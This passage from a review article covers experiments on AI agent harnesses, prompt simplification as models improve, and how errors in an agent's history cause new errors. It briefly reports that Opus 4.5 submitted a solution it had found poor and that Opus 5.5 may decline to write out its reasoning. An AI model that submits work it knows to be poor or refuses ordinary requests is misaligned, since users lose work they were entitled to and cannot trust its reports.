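A cleaner way to test the view is to keep the model fixed and swap the whole harness. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. All five used GPT-4o, a model now more than two years old. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the other four each solved between 102 and 119. Only 52 issues were solved by all five agents, while 184 were solved by at least one.

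Hao and colleagues treat the 37 issues that the best agent missed and another solved as room for improving the harness. Some of those extra solutions may be due to chance, because agents vary from run to run and five runs of one agent would also solve more issues in total than one run. The best agent solved at least 28 more issues than any other agent, and that lead is harder to attribute to chance.

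In their main experiment, which is more recent, GPT-5 mini did the tasks while Claude Opus 4.5 read its trajectories and rewrote its prompts, workflows, tools and memory. On problems not used in the rewriting, the agent averaged 66.15 across 13 sets of tasks, against 60.05 for the best of three human-designed methods. When GPT-5 mini also did the rewriting, it failed to beat the human designs in most areas. So part of the gain may be knowledge that the stronger model wrote down for the weaker one. This still improves the agent without changing its weights, but someone who already uses the strongest model may not get that part of the gain.

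The best-known comparison comes from LangChain. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with GPT-5.2-Codex as the model throughout. LangChain has an interest in the result because it sells LangSmith, the tool it used to record and analyse the agent's failures.

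The gain is about 12 tasks. If each score came from one pass through the benchmark, each has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. LangChain also found its improvements by studying failures on the benchmark, and Trivedy mentions no separate set of tasks for the final test. The 66.5% may therefore overstate how well the harness does on new work, although Trivedy warns against changes that suit only one task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% in an earlier version of the harness, which LangChain had not tuned for that model.

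Other comparisons found smaller differences or none. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person needs for it. METR ran Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own default harnesses and in their developers' specialized products, Claude Code and Codex. Neither product seemed to do better than METR's harnesses, even though one of those is little more than the basic loop of acting and reading the result. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that harnesses built for a particular benchmark can outperform one general-purpose harness.

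METR's result bears on a disagreement among supporters of the harness view. Lopopolo prefers to build on the model developer's harness, because the model was trained with that harness's tools. Osmani thinks a custom harness can do better, and points out that Opus 4.6 scored far lower on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code than in a custom harness. If METR's tasks are typical, the choice between two good harnesses may matter little. The big gains would then come from fixing a bad harness or adapting one to an unusual set of tasks.

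### What whole-harness comparisons bundle together

Even a large and repeatable gain wouldn't show which part of a harness caused it. Hao and colleagues' five agents differed in prompts, workflows and tools all at once. LangChain lists its changes, so it's possible to sort them by whether they alter what the model reads, which calls happen, or both:

| LangChain's change | What it alters |
|---|---|
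| Instructions to plan, build, test and fix | What the model reads |
| A notice that automated tests will grade the work, with advice on file paths and edge cases | What the model reads |
| A map of the folders and a list of installed tools, supplied at the start | What the model reads |
| Warnings about the remaining time | What the model reads |
| A suggestion to reconsider after many edits to the same file | What the model reads |
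| A check at the exit that sends the agent back to verify its work | Both |
| More reasoning for planning and verification, less for building | Neither directly: it sets how much the model reasons in each call |

Five of the seven changes only add text, and none changes only the calls. A supporter of the context view could reasonably count this result as evidence for that view, which is consistent with Trivedy's view of harnesses as delivery mechanisms for context.

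One change may have produced most of the improvement, however, so counting changes doesn't settle the question. Before the changes, the agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread its own code, decide it looked fine and stop. The exit check addresses this failure. The new instructions also tell the agent to run tests, and the results are evidence from outside the model, which proponents of the harness view value. The added text and the added checking therefore work together as one mechanism.

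The reasoning setting also makes the improvement harder to interpret. The agent scored 53.9% with the highest setting throughout, because it ran out of time on many tasks, and 63.6% with the next setting down. Trivedy doesn't say which setting the original 52.8% used. If it was the highest, much of the improvement may have come from the agent finishing on time.

A more careful experiment could separate some of these causes. LangChain could keep the exit check but replace its reminder with a bare instruction to continue. If the score stayed the same, the extra calls would be responsible, and if it fell, the reminder's wording would matter. LangChain could also move the reminder to the opening prompt and remove the exit check. Fan and colleagues varied components one at a time in roughly this way.

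This matters mainly to a team that wants to build a harness or has to decide what to keep when the next model arrives, since a team choosing between two finished harnesses only needs to know which one does better on its own tasks. When Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the application builder by cutting many parts at once, the engineer couldn't match the original's performance or tell which of the missing parts had been important, and went back to removing them one by one.

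## The view that better models reduce the need for both

Anthropic's engineer could remove the sprints and context resets from the application builder because newer Claude models no longer had the weaknesses they compensated for. Some people expect most context management and control structure to become unnecessary as models improve. They agree that it helps current models, but think developers should delete whatever a new model doesn't need.

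### Structure as a patch

*Unhobbling agent harnesses* (Martin, 2026), an Anthropic post, presents the argument with a drawing of performance against the amount of structure in a harness. Performance rises with structure to a peak, then falls. A newer model's curve peaks higher and at less structure, so a harness that suited the old model constrains the new one. The drawing is conceptual and plots no data.

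The falling part of the curve has two plausible causes. A check uses tokens and time even when it finds nothing. A fixed rule is also sometimes wrong, because its author wrote it without seeing the task. The rule goes from helping to doing harm once the model's own judgement would be wrong less often than the rule.

Checks can quickly lose their value as models improve. In the earlier made-up example of a 100-step task with errors on 1% of steps, checks raised the chance of success from 37% to 82%. If a new model makes a hundredth as many errors, it succeeds 99.0% of the time without the checks and 99.8% with them, and the checks use as many resources as before. On a task of 10,000 steps, though, the new model's chance of success is again 37% without checks and 82% with them. So a better model can make a harness unnecessary for every task people gave earlier models, but they may still need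 one for the tasks they give it next.

The idea resembles an earlier argument in Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods that exploit growing computation work best in the long run. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study, applies the lesson to harnesses, suggesting that structure may compensate for a weak model and later restrict a strong one. One builder said that "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve" even if the team has changed nothing. The study also quotes the view that some problems remain when the model improves, and it advises teams to separate durable structure from patches.

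### The Claude Code prompt

The best-known example is Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions sent with every request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had cut over 80% of the prompt for its newest models, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

One of the old rules was that Claude should write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some code, but accepted the trade-off because older models often wrote incorrect comments. In the new prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

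The replacement is still an instruction, and it makes the model depend more on the rest of its context, since the existing code now sets the standard. That works well if the existing code is good, but the OpenAI team that wrote no code by hand found that Codex also copied bad patterns from the repository.

Anthropic also deleted repeated instructions. Older models sometimes needed an instruction twice, once in the main prompt and once in a tool's description. Anthropic now advises against examples of tool use, because they confine newer models to what the examples show. In transcripts of its staff's work, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

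Deleting rules changes only what the model reads, but Anthropic also changed the control structure by adding decisions and calls. It moved the instructions for verification and code review into *skills*, guides that the agent can open when it needs them. The agent must now search for the full definitions of some tools before using them. Claude also saves memories automatically, which Anthropic used to encourage users to do by hand. Some of the removed text still reaches the model on tasks that call for it, so the 80% figure overstates how much the model does without. The redesign partly shifted the job of choosing context from the developer to the model.

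The evidence that nothing was lost is also weak. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations or give their margins of error. Coding evaluations mostly test whether the code works, while many of the old rules dealt with comments, unrequested documents and rare disasters such as deleted files, so a benchmark could easily miss a decline in those areas. Anthropic also doesn't report making the same cuts for an older model, so some of the deleted text may never have helped.

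### Old fixes under new models

In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) compared, on a small scale, how much the same rules and skills helped a weaker and a stronger model. Cortex is a tool that writes rules and skills for a coding agent and keeps one only if the agent does better with it in repeated trials. The test repository had four conventions that code can break and still work, such as reading the current time only through the project's own clock module. On tasks that Cortex had not seen, one set of rules and skills raised the pass rate by 66.7 percentage points under Claude Haiku 4.5, the model it was made for. Under the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the same set added 5.6 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 13.9. Cortex then tested each of the set's four items by removing it, and marked two as unnecessary.

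Only the written text varied here, and the result fits the argument closely. Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions, so the text could add little. It may have learned them from the repository's contribution guide, which stated them. A team whose conventions exist only in people's heads would probably see a smaller drop, since no model can infer a rule without evidence of it. The result also comes from a single set of rules in a repository built for the test.

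*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested fixes made in a repository of job applications, language study and administrative records that AI agents edited daily. For each of five past failures, the study restored the repository to its state just before the fix and ran the original task three times with the fix and three times without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the old failure didn't happen even without the fix.

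The exception was a failure to update the documentation's skill count after adding a skill. The failure recurred without its fix, and an automatic check on each commit stopped it every time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's explanation is that documentation goes out of date because the repository changes, regardless of the model's habits.

Three runs are too few to show that a failure has gone, because a failure that occurs in 30% of runs has a 34% chance of not appearing in any of the three. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to the new model, because when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated the cover-letter test for forbidden dashes on older models, a dash appeared only once. But if the pattern holds, teams can expect to drop rules about a model's bad habits sooner than checks on facts that keep changing.

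### The support-desk tests

In December 2026 Martin reported two tests of unnecessary checking on a self-described toy benchmark of 44 support-desk tickets. The first added a prompt instruction that made Claude Opus 5.5 repeat the order lookup after each refund or escalation, which raised the average cost per ticket from 1.59 to 1.95 cents, or about 23%. The second changed the control structure so that a reviewer model checked every tool call before it ran, which raised the cost from 1.81 to 3.42 cents, or about 89%. Neither change improved performance.

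Martin says that Claude models since Opus 5 check their own work without being asked, which would explain why more checking added nothing. But a test of 44 tickets can miss rare mistakes. An error that occurs on one ticket in 50 has a 41% chance of not appearing in 44.

The percentages also make the checks sound more expensive than they are. The second lookup adds 0.36 cents per ticket. If a wrong refund costs a company $20 (a made-up figure), the lookup pays for itself if it prevents one wrong refund in about 5,600 tickets. The reviewer would have to prevent one in about 1,240. The tests show that these checks aren't worth having just to raise the average score on easy tickets, but not whether a company should drop them where mistakes are expensive.

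Other old instructions can now do direct harm. Before models had built-in reasoning, developers told Claude to think out loud or gave it a "think" tool to use between actions. Claude 4 models could reason between tool calls without help, which made the tool mostly unnecessary. Opus 5.5 may decline a request to write out its reasoning.

### Whether the choice of harness matters less for strong models

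If harness structure mainly compensates for models' weaknesses, the difference between a simple harness and an elaborate one should shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running each of ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works through the command line, and OpenCode, a full product.

On 300 software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the two harnesses almost tied, at 34.3% and 33.7%. The weakest DeepSeek model also gained little from OpenCode, and the mid-strength ones gained the most. A model may need some ability before it can use a complex harness.

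On tasks that ask for a whole program from scratch, the trend reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full set of 200 such tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 51.68 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.14 to 52.48. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a harness becomes useful again on longer tasks. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained recent models specifically on issue repair, which would make a harness look unnecessary for that task even if other tasks still need one.

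Wider comparisons are also mixed. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 simulated work tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness (a rank correlation of −0.76), but those scores include partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and that score varied little, yet the share of tasks it completed in full differed by 9.12 points between its best and worst harness. Some of that difference is chance, because each combination ran only once and the best and worst of seven results would probably differ even if the harnesses were equally good. Still, the full-completion rate is the more relevant measure for anyone who needs finished work.

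How much written instruction suits a model doesn't seem to depend on its strength either. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) varied only the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 95.8% of 24 small tasks with a two-line prompt and on 58.3% after Cho added a four-step procedure. All ten failures with the added procedure were answers in the wrong format. Qwen3.5-122B did best with the longest prompt, but it solved only one more task than with the shortest, and every task ran only once.

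METR's test of developers' own products suggests that a lot of engineering can add little. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat the basic loop in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which isn't a significant difference. The test covers only two models of about the same age, so it can't show a trend as models improve.

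Triframe, METR's own harness, is far from minimal. Before each action, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with much longer instructions. The GPT-5 comparison is therefore between two ways of adding structure, not between a simple harness and a complex one. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code, in case the original was too small, and the result barely changed.

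In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may avoid unchecking items on a list. Claude Code is mostly for people who check the work as it proceeds, and a user might have caught the poor solution.

### A preregistered test on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests the prediction most directly. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data. One was that performance would differ less between harnesses for the most capable models.

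The experiment used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each, five models and three harnesses:

- *ReAct* was the basic loop of acting and reading the result.
- In *planner-actor-rater*, one role planned, a second acted, and a third judged the answer and could send the work back. All three shared the history of the task.
- In *planner-then-executor*, the model first wrote a plan without using any tools. It then started again from a fresh prompt that contained the plan, and carried it out.

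The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst harness. The last column leaves out ReAct, for a reason explained below.

| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, without ReAct or faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
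| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The choice of harness clearly affected some models more than others, but the results did not consistently match the prediction that stronger models would be affected less. With faulty runs excluded, the difference between harnesses at Level 1 shrinks from 25 points for the weakest Claude model to 3 for the strongest, as predicted. At Level 2, however, the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, has the largest difference of all, 28 points. Starace rejected the prediction and concluded that the influence of the harness won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

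The 28-point difference for Opus excludes runs in which a web tool returned an error that Anthropic's software library couldn't read. There were 314 such runs, all with Claude models. Counting them as failures halves the difference to 14 points, but excluding them may overstate it. The error code meant that the requested web address was no longer in the context, and Starace found this pattern where compaction had removed the earlier tool calls containing addresses. The fault is therefore partly a failure of context management, and it happens in long runs, which are probably on harder questions. If half of the 43 faulty runs in Opus's best harness would otherwise have succeeded, the difference would be about 22 points.

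The difference in tools is a bigger problem. ReAct had a web browser that kept its state from one step to the next, while the two planning harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Between the two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, Opus's score differed by only 1.3 points. Haiku, the weakest model, was by far the most sensitive to which planning harness it used. The last column therefore supports the rejected prediction better than the headline result does, although Gemini is still an exception.

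Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, contrary to the original plan, because pilot runs had shown unpredictable costs. Switching reasoning off probably favours the planning harnesses. A model that can reason before and between its actions can make a plan without a separate planner, which is why Martin considers "think" tools outdated. The study may therefore have measured how well harness structure replaces an ability the models normally have.

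Even the two harnesses with the same tools differ in more than their control structure. The executor starts from a fresh prompt that contains a plan, while the actor in the other harness reads the shared history, including earlier attempts. Gemini did 10.9 points better with the fresh prompt, and Haiku did 26.2 points worse. Either the cleaner context or the lack of a rater could explain these differences. Starace could test the two explanations separately by keeping the rater and giving the actor a fresh prompt in each round.

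One finding shows that some structure saves more work than it adds, which counts against the idea that structure is mostly overhead. On Level 2, agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor was both the most accurate combination at that level and the cheapest per correct answer.

### Procedures that a model could devise itself

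A stronger version of the view is that capable models will come up with useful procedures on their own, so developers won't have to build a harness for each kind of task. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested this with an agent based on Codex that used the same code, prompts and tools in every environment. The agent solved mazes, did the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, and played ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover.

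The baseline prompt told the agent to continue until it had finished. A second version told it to stop and report whenever it ran into a problem or felt unsure. A script then reminded the agent of its goal, suggested rereading the task description when needed, and told it to carry on. No person read the reports. A third version, used only for ARC-AGI-3, also had the script restart the game after every loss. The agent's instructions already said to do this, so the script added no information. Rodionov also ran a harness built for ARC-AGI-3, which organized the observations by level and attempt and required a written model of the game.

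The scores combine the levels completed with how few actions the agent needed, out of 100:

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | Scripted restarts added | Specialized harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 |

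Changing one instruction added 1.4 to 7.3 points. It also helped in seven of eight maze comparisons, but Terminal-Bench scores changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others. The scripted restarts closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialized harness. So even a strong model that has the right rule in its context can do better when a program carries out the rule.

Whether the specialized harness matters less for the stronger model depends on how its advantage is measured. Its lead over the baseline falls from 25.6 points in the first row to 8.3 in the last, which is consistent with the predicted decline. But it recovers 35% of the points the baseline missed in the first row and 79% in the last, so by that measure it helps more with the better model, at least in these games.

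More context also affected the two models differently. Playing seven tutorial mazes first made GPT-5.5 do worse on the final maze in every comparison. GPT-5.6-sol did better at extra high effort, but the effects at maximum effort were small and mixed. This is some evidence that a better model needs less protection from a long history, though the tutorials were relevant and a history full of errors might have a different effect.

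The same results let us compare changing the model with changing the harness, which few other experiments do. At extra high effort, GPT-5.6-sol scored 70.81 in the plain harness, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 71.11 in the specialized one. Upgrading the model therefore raised the score about as much as switching to the specialized harness did, while using about a quarter as many tokens, weighted by price. Doing both raised the score to 92.24.

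Some of the harness's contribution may be extra computation, however. On ARC-AGI-3, every version that scored higher also used more tokens. With GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, the specialized harness used 1.7 times as many as the baseline. Rodionov didn't compare the versions at equal token use, so a plain agent that used the same number of tokens, with the extra ones going to second attempts, might have closed part of the remaining gap.

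## Whether past errors in the context cause new ones

An agent is usually less accurate at its hundredth step than at its first, although the formula *p*ᵗ assumes that its accuracy stays constant. This could be because the context is longer or because it contains more of the agent's own mistakes. If length is the problem, cutting almost any old material from the context should help, but if the mistakes are the problem, the harness has to find them first, which is much harder. In an ordinary run, length and mistakes increase together, so watching agents work isn't enough to tell which one is responsible.

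### The running sum

Sinha and colleagues built a task simple enough to separate them. The prompt gives the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives one word, and the model has to reply with only the total of the values of all the words given so far. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

Here are four turns with values from the published prompt. The last two columns show a model that slips at turn two and then adds correctly:

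| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Total after a slip | Turn correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | No |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −29 | Yes |

*Turn accuracy* counts a turn as correct if the model correctly adds the new value to its own previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. If a single error puts the total off by ten, every later total is also off by ten, but only the turn with the error counts as incorrect. So when turn accuracy falls, the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying old ones forward.

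Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models took the test without reasoning before their answers. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99%, the formula gives 69 turns before that happens. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The models could look up a word or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, so the hard part seems to be keeping the total while doing both.

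### Histories with a chosen error rate

To find out why turn accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn, varying only the context. Two histories leading up to turn 100 are about the same length, so if the model does worse after the one with more errors, length can't be the reason. A history with no errors isolates the effect of length, because past mistakes can't explain any decline since turn one.

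Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but this drop shrank as model size increased. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect, so scale fixed the length problem, at least up to 100 turns. Scale did not remove self-conditioning, though. Even in the largest models, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

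The effect doesn't show up in every task. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models continue radio conversations from either their own earlier replies or the true ones. Averaged over all the prompts, using the true history did not significantly improve the replies. Under one overloaded prompt, however, the replies drifted away from the correct ones within ten turns when the models read their own history, but did not drift over all 36 turns when they read the true history. A model's own history may do little harm until something else has caused errors.

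### Which remedies worked

Sinha and colleagues also tried several ways to stop the decline, apart from using larger models:

- *Asking the model to check itself.* At each turn the prompt told the model to re-check its previous total and recalculate if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models early on, but the checking filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
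- *A sliding window.* The model saw only the most recent turns. Accuracy improved considerably, and more so with a smaller window.
- *Majority voting.* Voting on the answer at each turn helped only slightly, even with as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have used.
- *Thinking before answering.* Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept a stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

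The sliding window works here because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. A coding agent that remembered only its last few turns might lose the user's request. The window both removes errors and shortens the context, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered. *LEAD* (2026) compared cutting the context with splitting a task into isolated steps, and found that isolation mattered more.

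Voting may work better on smaller steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model execute MD5, a standard algorithm for computing digital fingerprints, through a long chain of dependent tool calls. It made the arithmetic reliable by repeating each elementary operation and comparing the answers, and it presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors.

It's less clear why thinking works. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern in their context. Or the harness may help by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model starts each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up the words from the beginning, which is possible only because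 the user's messages still contain every word.

The training can't be sufficient by itself, because Qwen3 models with the same weights resisted bad histories with thinking on but did worse after them with thinking off. Writing out some reasoning isn't enough either. Gemma3 models that followed an instruction to think step by step still did worse after bad histories, though their old reasoning had to stay in the context because they stopped reasoning altogether when the harness removed it.

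Thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of earlier mistake, either. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. They report that wrong answers in the context lowered performance by 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming. Those answers were attempts at the same problem, so the model could repeat them. In the running sum, the last answer is almost never the right answer to the next turn, so the model may be less likely to copy it.

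### Failed actions in an agent's history

To see whether the same thing happens in agents, whose work is very different from keeping a running sum, Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimated that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. In these cases, the agent typically repeated its own earlier mistakes until the run failed.

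Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this kind of evidence is weak because someone reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They recommend stopping the agent midway, changing only the history it reads, and letting it continue from the same state.

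Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, did roughly this in ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B. Without intervention, runs that contained no failed actions succeeded 40.1% of the time, and runs in which failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history succeeded 6.7% of the time. Hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, however. So the researchers stopped runs partway and inserted one to three turns, each with an invalid action and its error message, that left the simulated house unchanged. For comparison they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The agent had as many actions left as before. These are the changes in the success rate, in percentage points:

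| Turns inserted | Failed actions, a quarter of the way in | Neutral turns, a quarter of the way in | Failed actions, halfway | Neutral turns, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed actions lower performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length, so their content has a real but modest effect. This effect doesn't grow consistently with the number of failures, and with three inserted turns, neutral text alone causes about two thirds of the loss. The 33-point gap between clean and error-filled runs is therefore probably due in large part to task difficulty, although the worst histories contained far more errors than three turns can hold.

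Removing the latest failed turn also raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. It's not clear how much of the larger gain is due to the missing errors, because it comes from a different set of runs, those with at least two failures to remove, and because deletion also shortens the context.

An agent also differs from a running sum in that its mistakes can change the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue them. Editing the history to show that the agent had saved the right value, while the wrong one was still stored, lowered the share of remaining items that the models got right from 50% to 44%. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value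 raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. An error-free history is harmless in the running sum because there is nothing outside the history to misrepresent, but for an agent, the record of an error can be the only sign that something still needs fixing.

### Three skills in one ledger

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored separate skills within each step of a 400-step task, whereas turn accuracy marks the whole turn right or wrong. The model, Qwen3-8B with thinking off, received one record at a time, with a code, two numbers and a random token. It had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines, and the model read its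 own earlier answers throughout each run.

The skills aged very differently:

- *Counting* produced no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine.
- *Local processing*, meaning the code and the sum, had an error rate of about 0.4% per step from start to finish on the first machine, though a moderate increase is possible.
- *Duplicate recognition* got worse. The chance of a first error was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% after it.

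Even the last result doesn't show a general loss of ability, because the model missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late in the run than early on. The task got harder as there were more codes to remember. Most of the additional errors were missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, which can only occur late, and false alarms about new codes, which rose from 1 before step 200 to 39 after it on the first machine.

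Serval also checked whether earlier errors could have caused the late ones, by counting only steps with no previous error of any kind. Duplicate errors still rose, from about 0.1% of steps to a little over 1%. The late figure comes from only five errors per machine, and the check was chosen after the data were seen. Still, the result suggests that some of the decline on long tasks happens without self-conditioning.

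The next experiment shows that irrelevant text can cause errors independently of context length and earlier mistakes. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each new record and removed it before the next one, so that it never built up in the history. At step 100, the block made the context only about 14% longer. Local processing hardly changed, but the counter now failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and on one of them 5,072 of 8,000 answers had the wrong count.

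Useful text also broke the counter. Adding a list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors to about a quarter, but the counter broke in all 20 runs, at around step 18 instead of step 114 with the irrelevant text. A developer who measured only duplicates would have considered the list an improvement. A list of useless codes in the same format was about as harmful, so the harm probably didn't come from the list's usefulness.

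To see what the counter depended on, Serval added ten to a single count in the history. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. A model that goes from 110 to 111 when the right answers are 100 and 101 is adding correctly, so its turn accuracy would be perfect. The ledger therefore shows that an old error can persist, whereas Sinha and colleagues found with the running sum that old errors make new ones more likely. Both problems affect a user who needs the right total, but the remedies differ because a single correction might stop an old error from persisting and wouldn't necessarily prevent new ones.

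An accurate reminder of the last count, repeated before every record, returned the altered counter to the correct value within two steps in every run. The repeated reminder also prevented failures in the tests with irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 5 never returned to the correct count and another 4 recovered but then failed again.

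A program supplied the correct answer for the reminder, which is easy to arrange when the answer is the number of messages so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested a similar approach on harder records, such as budgets and stock levels, over 100 turns. With the full history, the accuracy of three older models fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state raised accuracy by 52 to 59 points. As Şenol notes, the summary shortened the context, removed the model's old answers and supplied the right state all at once, so the experiment tests a remedy but doesn't show whether the old answers caused the decline.

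Serval's results come from one small model on one artificial task, and adding one is much easier than looking up and adding a two-digit number. The results don't refute self-conditioning, but they show that longer context and earlier errors aren't the only possible causes of new errors. The text just before the model's answer may also disrupt a skill that was working.

### How irrelevant text reaches the answer

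In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to see how such a disruption might happen. A transformer predicts the next word from its internal state at the last position in the text, so earlier words can affect the prediction only if their influence reaches that position. Components called *attention heads* carry it there.

One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. If all the other scores had stayed the same, that would have cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third. They traced the influence of such sentences through several stages:

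1. Early in the computation, the model adds associated information to its representations of both "Germany" and "Computers". What it adds to "Germany" is practically the same with or without the irrelevant sentence, so it hasn't lost its knowledge of the country.
2. Some heads copy content from the earlier words to the last position, even when nothing in the text calls for it. The paper calls this "parroting".
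3. Heads in the middle layers pick out words that fit the question, such as cities. They mostly ignore unrelated text.
4. A small group, which the paper calls *intrusion heads*, shifts part of its attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then add content related to computers at the last position and contribute less support for "Berlin".

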